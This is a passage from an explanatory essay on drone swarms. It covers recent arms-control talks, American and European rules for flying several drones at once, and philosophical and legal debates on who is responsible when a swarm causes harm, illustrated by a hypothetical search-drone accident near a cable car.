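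According to РБК-Україна's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, American and Russian delegates deleted a passage requiring a person to check military targets identified by AI before a strike. That requirement might have helped keep reassigned attacks under human control. A swarm could still have replaced a lost drone, but a person would have had to check any newly found target before the swarm attacked it.

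The Convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding treaty, but the conference didn't agree. It gave the experts two years to develop an instrument by consensus and recommend whether it should be binding. Earlier in the week, some formal meetings were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure, according to diplomats cited in InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026).

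The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one. Both reactions are fair, since the experts are now tasked with producing an instrument rather than just discussing one, but any member can still block it in 2028. States that want a treaty could also negotiate outside the Convention, as others did to ban cluster munitions in 2008. They might finish sooner, but the main military powers would probably stay out.

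### Civil flights with several drones

Civil rules are more specific about the number of drones. In the United States, section 107.35 of the rules for small drones prohibits one person from piloting more than one at a time. The FAA can waive this if the operator shows that the flight will be safe, and drone light shows fly under such waivers. Applicants must explain how the pilot will supervise the group and what happens if a drone fails or loses its link. The pilot must also make sure a drone won't pose an undue hazard if they lose control of it for any reason.

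In August 2025, the FAA proposed separate rules, called Part 108, for routine flights beyond the operator's sight. The rules would rely on automated flight and put more responsibility on the company than on an individual pilot. Under the simpler of two kinds of approval, a delivery company could have up to 100 active drones.

In the European Union, flying several drones at once generally falls outside the "open" category, which covers low-risk flights that need no prior approval. The operator instead needs an authorisation in the "specific" category, based on a risk assessment. Most operators use an assessment method called SORA, and EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, adopted version 2.5 of it in 2025. The operator defines the airspace the drones will use and a buffer on the ground around it, and describes what the drones and crew will do if a link fails or a drone leaves that airspace.

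A simple rule makes the buffer as wide as the drone's flying height. Ignoring air resistance, a drone that loses power at 40 metres would land outside the buffer if it was moving horizontally at more than about 14 metres per second.

SORA also requires that no likely single failure take a drone out of its approved airspace. In a group, a single failure can affect several drones at once. In Orlando, one wrong setting moved both the flight paths and the fence that should have contained them. In a swarm that shares positions, a spoofed anchor could mislead every drone in the same way, so an operator would have to show that the fence doesn't depend on the anchor's position. Neither the American nor the European rules require the surviving drones to finish the mission, because aviation regulators are concerned with where a failed drone comes down.

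The EU's AI Act adds little for military swarms because it excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a government or a company runs them. If a fire brigade adopts the same recognition software for searches, the exclusion no longer applies. Even then, the Act leaves most requirements for civil drones to aviation law. When the EU writes new aviation rules, it must take into account the Act's standards for high-risk AI, including human oversight.

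## Who is responsible for what a swarm does

When a machine injures someone, people want to know who caused the injury, who deserves blame, who owes an explanation and who has to pay. After an accident with a hand tool, one person is often responsible in all four ways. Responsibility for a swarm accident may be split among different people, and some philosophers argue that there may be nobody to blame.

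### A search drone hits a cable

A fire brigade is using six drones to search a wooded valley for a missing walker. A cable car crosses the valley, so the operator has closed the airspace within 15 metres of the cable. Drone 4 is over a clearing where it receives satellite signals, and it serves as the group's anchor.

At 14:10:00, drone 4 hits a tree and stops transmitting. Five seconds later, the others count it as lost and auction its unfinished strips. Drone 5 wins the ones next to the cable. The operator's display shows the new assignment for ten seconds, with a button to reject it. The display also gives drone 5's position error as two metres.

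That figure was correct when drone 4 sent its last message, but drone 5 has since relied on its own measured movements and drifted by 0.4 metres per second. At 14:11:00, its estimated position is 24 metres from the cable, well outside the closed zone, but it is actually at the cable. The drone hits the cable and falls on a woman on the path below, breaking her shoulder.

The developer had fixed this fault three weeks earlier. In version 3.2, the stated error stays the same after the group loses an anchor. In version 3.3, it grows with time, and drones keep further away from obstacles as it grows. The brigade's maintenance contractor installed 3.3 on five drones, but drone 5 was away for repair and came back with 3.2. The aviation authority had approved the flights after a test in which the group lost a drone and carried on, but that drone wasn't an anchor.

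| | Knew | Didn't know | Could have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Drone 5 was taking over strips near the cable | Its position error was growing | Reject the assignment or recall the group |
| Developer | Version 3.2 had the fault | One drone still used it | Make the drones refuse to fly with mixed versions |
| Maintainer | Drone 5 had version 3.2 | What the update fixed | Update the drone or ground it |
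| Authority | The path would stay open | The test had left out the loss of an anchor | Require that test or a closed path |

Each of the four could have prevented the injury, but none had all the information.

### The responsibility-gap argument

The philosopher Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), begins with ordinary machines. A manual tells the operator what a machine will do, which puts the operator in control of it. The operator is responsible for the results if the machine behaves as described, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. For example, someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the candle's maker is responsible if the candle explodes.

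Matthias argues that this division fails for machines that keep learning in use. He imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in a tower block and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own parameters. A machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors, so not every error is a manufacturing fault.

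Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies similar reasoning to weapons. His example is an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. Put together, the argument runs as follows:

1. It is fair to blame people for an outcome only if they could foresee it and had enough control to prevent it.
2. Nobody could foresee or control what the machine did. It had learned or chosen its behaviour after leaving the developer's hands, and the operator's orders didn't determine that choice.
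3. Blaming the machine makes no sense, because punishment requires something that can suffer.
4. Therefore, nobody can fairly take the blame.

Matthias considers learning machines too useful to give up, so he wants law and moral practice to change. Sparrow argues that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for each death, so he thinks armies shouldn't use such weapons.

The cable accident doesn't fit the second premise, because the developer knew about the fault. To make the argument as strong as possible, we can suppose instead that all six drones have the latest software, which includes a learned policy that adapts during flight. Drone 5 has learned to fly close to cables because this shortens its route and saves battery. Matthias gives a similar example, in which a robot pet learns to gallop because this saves power, and then runs into a child.

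Even here, the argument depends on what "foresee" means. Nobody could foresee this particular collision, but a competent developer could foresee that a drone that experiments in flight will sometimes do it near an obstacle. A driver who closes her eyes for ten seconds can't foresee whom she will hit either, but people still blame her for taking the risk. Matthias allows that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling lifts without properly advertising their dangers, but he treats this as a separate point, when in many accidents it is the main one.

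### Can commanders, developers or states fill the gap?

One reply to the argument is that commanders answer for the risks they take when they deploy a machine. Sparrow compares this with long-range artillery, where an officer who orders fire accepts that some shells will miss. He objects that an autonomous weapon is supposed to choose its own targets, and the more it does so, the less its commander controls the result. He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough to escape their commander's control but too young to answer for what they do.

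That comparison also supports the opposite conclusion. People do blame a commander who sends children into battle, because he left life-and-death decisions to those who can't be held responsible for them. He chose to send them, even though he may not have controlled each killing. A commander who releases a swarm without good evidence of how it will behave is responsible for the same reason.

If the evidence was good, there may be nobody to blame. Suppose tests show that the brigade's swarm will injure somebody in one search out of 100,000 and save a life in one out of 50. Launching it is reasonable, even if this search turns out to be one that injures somebody. Matthias accepts that some ordinary accidents are nobody's fault, such as the loss of a remotely controlled vehicle in a sandstorm on Mars. Sparrow accepts this for war too, but he objects to weapons for which such accidents would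 be typical. The strength of his case therefore depends on how often a careful commander would still be surprised by what the weapon does.

A commander's responsibility also depends on the information available. Sparrow points out that his problem returns when a person makes the final decision but relies on software for the facts, as a fighter pilot does when a computer labels aircraft as friendly or hostile. The brigade's operator saw an error figure of two metres and had ten seconds to object. It would be unfair to blame her for not objecting unless her training had covered how losing an anchor affects that figure.

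Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do. They call this a "blank check". The injured woman would then know whom to hold responsible, and a fire chief who had signed such a promise would have a strong reason to ask about software versions. But the promise doesn't give the chief any control over the fleet, and a chief without the power to ground it would be volunteering to be a scapegoat.

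Developers can be responsible for faults they could have foreseen. Sparrow agrees that they are to blame if they were negligent, but argues that a manufacturer who discloses a limitation passes the responsibility to whoever uses the machine anyway. That is reasonable only if the warning reaches someone who can act on it. In the cable case, the warning to the maintainer was one line in the release notes, which stated that version 3.3 "improves error reporting". A clear warning would have stated that drones with version 3.2 may fly into obstacles after losing an anchor.

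Sparrow also compares programmers to parents, who aren't responsible for what their children do after leaving home. But a company that still updates its drones every few weeks has much more control over them than parents have over grown children. The company can correct a fault, recall a version or stop the drones from taking off. The comparison works better for a developer who sold the software years ago and can no longer change it.

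States can be responsible even when no individual is guilty. Under the law of armed conflict, a state is responsible for what members of its armed forces do, and may owe compensation. Civil law has similar rules. In Germany, for instance, the keeper of an aircraft, including a drone, must pay for injuries to people on the ground even if nobody proves fault. Under such a rule, the keeper would have to pay for the woman's treatment even if nobody found out why drone 5 hit the cable.

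Liability without fault settles who pays much better than it settles Sparrow's question of whether someone answers for the decision to take a life. A brigade whose insurer pays may not change its procedures, and a wealthy state can treat compensation as a running cost. Someone injured by a foreign army may also have no court in which to claim.

### What a swarm adds to a single machine

Most of this argument applies to a single autonomous drone too. A swarm makes responsibility harder to assign because the drones affect one another and people direct the group rather than each drone. When the US Air Force began testing its Perdix drones, planners asked for a flight plan for each one, as Ekelhof and Persi Paoli report in *Swarm Robotics* (2020), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR. The drones chose their paths in flight, so the planners had to approve a "box" of airspace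 instead.

Someone who approves a box for drones to fly in accepts every path inside it, including paths nobody has thought of. The fire brigade approved a box with a gap for the cable, which would have been a sensible limit if the drones' position estimates had been accurate.

The auction, not a person, chose drone 5 for the strips near the cable. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli note that such methods can let robots decide other robots' roles as well as their own. Suppose drone 5 bid 82 points and drone 6, which had the new software, bid 80. If drone 6 had been a few seconds closer, it would have won the strips and probably kept away from the cable. The injury therefore depended on where all the drones happened to be when drone 4 crashed.

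Leadership can pass from one drone to another in the same way. In some designs, one drone acts as the central controller, and if it fails, the drone with the lowest tail number or the highest altitude takes over. A commander may then depend on a drone that no person chose as leader. Under such a rule, drone 5 could have assigned tasks to the whole group using its wrong position.

Interaction can also cause harm when every part works as specified. Suppose drone 5 had correctly reported its error as 24 metres, but the program that assigns tasks came from another company and was specified for errors below five metres. That program ignores the warning and sends the drone to the cable. Matthias's rule for ordinary machines then gives no clear answer, because each program did what its manual described and neither manual covered using the two together.

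Ekelhof and Persi Paoli write that there seems to be no general method for deriving a group's behaviour from the rules its individual robots follow. Some of the experts they cite consider such behaviour inherently unpredictable, while others think at least its simple features are predictable. Predicting simple features may be enough for responsibility. For example, a developer who can't predict the drones' paths may still be able to guarantee that any drone without a recent position stays where it is. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli also reject the idea that a swarm necessarily escapes human control.

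### Many hands

In 1980, the political scientist Dennis Thompson described "the problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to hold any of them responsible. Helen Nissenbaum later applied the idea to computing. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) draws on her work to warn that responsibility for autonomous AI may become too diffuse to have any force. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that responsibility is harder to assign in more complex systems.

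In the cable accident, four parties each had enough control to prevent the injury, whereas in the cases Matthias describes, nobody had enough control over the machine. Each of the four can blame the other three. For example, the maintainer can argue that the developer should have blocked mixed versions, and the developer can argue that the maintainer should have installed the update.

Blame doesn't have to add up to one, so four responsible parties need not each bear a quarter of it. If two guards each lock one of a building's two fire exits, each is fully to blame for locking an exit, and neither is less guilty because of what the other did. Compensation payments, however, do have to add up to what the injured person is owed. A court may therefore divide the amount among the parties without implying that any of them was only partly careless.

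*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), which concerns people working with swarms in emergencies, lists four gaps that can open when many people and programs share a decision. There may be nobody who can legitimately be blamed. The people involved may be unable to explain why the system acted as it did. The public may get no explanation from the authorities. Or nobody may have been aware, able or motivated enough to prevent the harm.

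The last of these best describes the brigade. Investigators can find several people who made mistakes, but nobody had the job of comparing the six drones' software before the accident. The brigade could easily have fixed this by naming one person to confirm before each flight that all the drones had the same approved version, with the authority to cancel the flight if they didn't.

### When a swarm is under human control

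A person can operate a system without having meaningful control over it. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives the example of someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on. The paper proposes two conditions that a system must meet to be under meaningful human control, and both apply to everyone involved in its design and use, not just the operator.

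Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call the first condition tracking. The system has to respond to the human reasons that matter in the situation, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. One can test this by asking whether the system would behave differently if the facts were different. They describe software that told photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It gave good answers, but it had learned to look for snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

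In the cable case, the relevant human reason is that a drone shouldn't fly near an obstacle when its position is uncertain. Drone 5's software appeared to follow this reason, because it compared the stated error with the distance to the cable. But the stated error was an old number, and it would have been two metres whether the true error was two metres or 24. The software was responding to that number, much as the other program was responding to snow. After it lost drone 4, the swarm failed the tracking condition, although it had probably met that condition a minute earlier.

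Changing a system's surroundings can also help it meet this condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a self-driving car that can't drive safely around cyclists could stay under control if it had a separate lane. If the brigade had closed the path under the cable, the drone would still have crashed, but it wouldn't have hit anyone.

The other condition, tracing, requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also recognise that others may justifiably hold them responsible for those effects.

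The brigade's operator accepted that people would hold her responsible for the flight but didn't know that the displayed error could be out of date. The developer's engineers knew this but assumed that the brigade was responsible for each flight. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe almost the same situation in an army, where programmers know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility to commanders, who overestimate the weapon. They conclude that nobody meets the condition and that there is a responsibility gap.

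Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss the similar case of an airline pilot, who has a duty to check the aircraft before flying but has to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics for much of that check. If they fail, responsibility may trace back to them. Designers also have a duty not to make the pilot's check unreasonably difficult. By that standard, most of the responsibility in the cable case moves away from the operator, even though she could have telephoned the developer and so was arguably "in a position to understand". A warning before take-off that drone 5 had a different version would have moved much of the responsibility back to her.

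The tracing condition is fairly weak for a swarm because one suitable person is enough to satisfy it. An engineer at the developer's office might understand the fault and accept responsibility for it without knowing that the brigade was flying that day. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven partly address this by adding that tracing is about people who are able and motivated to prevent harm, not just about finding someone to blame. For a swarm, it would be sensible to also require that this person can stop the flight.

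Both conditions help establish whether someone can answer for an act, but other rules determine whether the act was permissible. For example, a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack may fully control it, and in that case is clearly guilty.

### What investigators and courts have decided

The light-show investigations traced the accidents to pilots' decisions and missing company checks, but those drones didn't react to one another. Court cases about cars are more comparable to swarms in one respect, because software was steering.

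In March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The safety driver, who was supposed to watch the road and intervene if necessary, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. US accident investigators had blamed her inattention but also criticised the company's safety culture. The person nearest the machine received the criminal penalty, although others had helped create the danger.

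A civil jury in Miami divided responsibility more widely in August 2025. It assigned a third of the fault for a fatal crash to Tesla and the rest to the driver, who had been using the company's Autopilot and had stopped watching the road. Tesla said it would appeal. A court could divide compensation for the cable accident in the same way. But both car cases involved a single vehicle, so neither the jury nor the prosecutors had to consider a task that had passed from one machine to another.

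### Records that would settle the case

To assign responsibility for the cable accident, investigators would need to reconstruct about a minute of flight from several kinds of records.

| Record | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Each drone's software version and settings | Drone 5 still had version 3.2 |
| Messages, with times of sending and arrival | When drone 4 fell silent and when the others reacted |
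| Position estimates with their stated uncertainty | Drone 5 gave its error as 2 metres |
| Bids and reassignments | Why drone 5 took the strips and drone 6 didn't |
| Human orders and the operator's display | Whether the operator had any reason to object |

Investigators need the stated uncertainty as well as the positions in the log. Without it, they could tell that drone 5 was in the wrong place, but not whether its software had any sign of this. They also need the drone's true position, which its own log can't provide. Here they can get it from the cable the drone hit, because surveyors know the cable's location. The point of impact was 24 metres from the drone's last estimate of its position.

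Times can be as important as positions. Suppose the operator's computer recorded a stop order at 14:10:58, and drone 5 recorded a collision at 14:11:00. If the two clocks could differ by three seconds, nobody can tell whether she gave the order before or after the collision. Investigators can work out the difference between the clocks from messages sent in both directions, if both machines recorded the times.

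With complete records, engineers can also replay the minute in a simulator, first with version 3.2 and then with 3.3. If the simulated drone hits the cable only with the old version, this is good evidence that the missing update contributed to the accident. If the drone used a learned policy, they would need the exact parameters it was using at the time. If the policy changed during the flight and nobody stored the changes, they can't replay the accident.

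Storing the messages takes little space. If six drones each send two 200-byte messages a second, the group produces 8.6 megabytes an hour, and every drone could keep a full copy. Camera images and raw sensor data take far more space, so they usually stay on the drone that recorded them.

If the fall destroys drone 5's memory, the other drones still have its broadcasts, including its bids, estimated positions and stated error of two metres. They don't have its camera images, internal calculations or anything from after its last message. At two messages a second and a speed of ten metres per second, up to five metres of flight would be missing. If the broadcasts didn't include the software version, the only evidence of it might be the maintainer's paperwork, and the maintainer has an interest in what that paperwork shows.

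Copies of a drone's data on other drones don't help if wind brings the whole group down in a lake. A copy on the ground would survive, but jamming may prevent the drones from sending one. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli cite researchers who warn that poor communication limits how much data a swarm can return, and that noise in the data can hide what the group was doing.

Gaps in the records can also help whoever should have kept them. A revised EU directive on product liability, adopted in 2024, counts software as a product and lets a court presume that a product was defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence. That helps an injured person when a company withholds logs it has. But if the only copy burned with the drone, there is nothing to disclose, so an authority that wants to find out what caused a crash has to require before the flight that copies be kept elsewhere.
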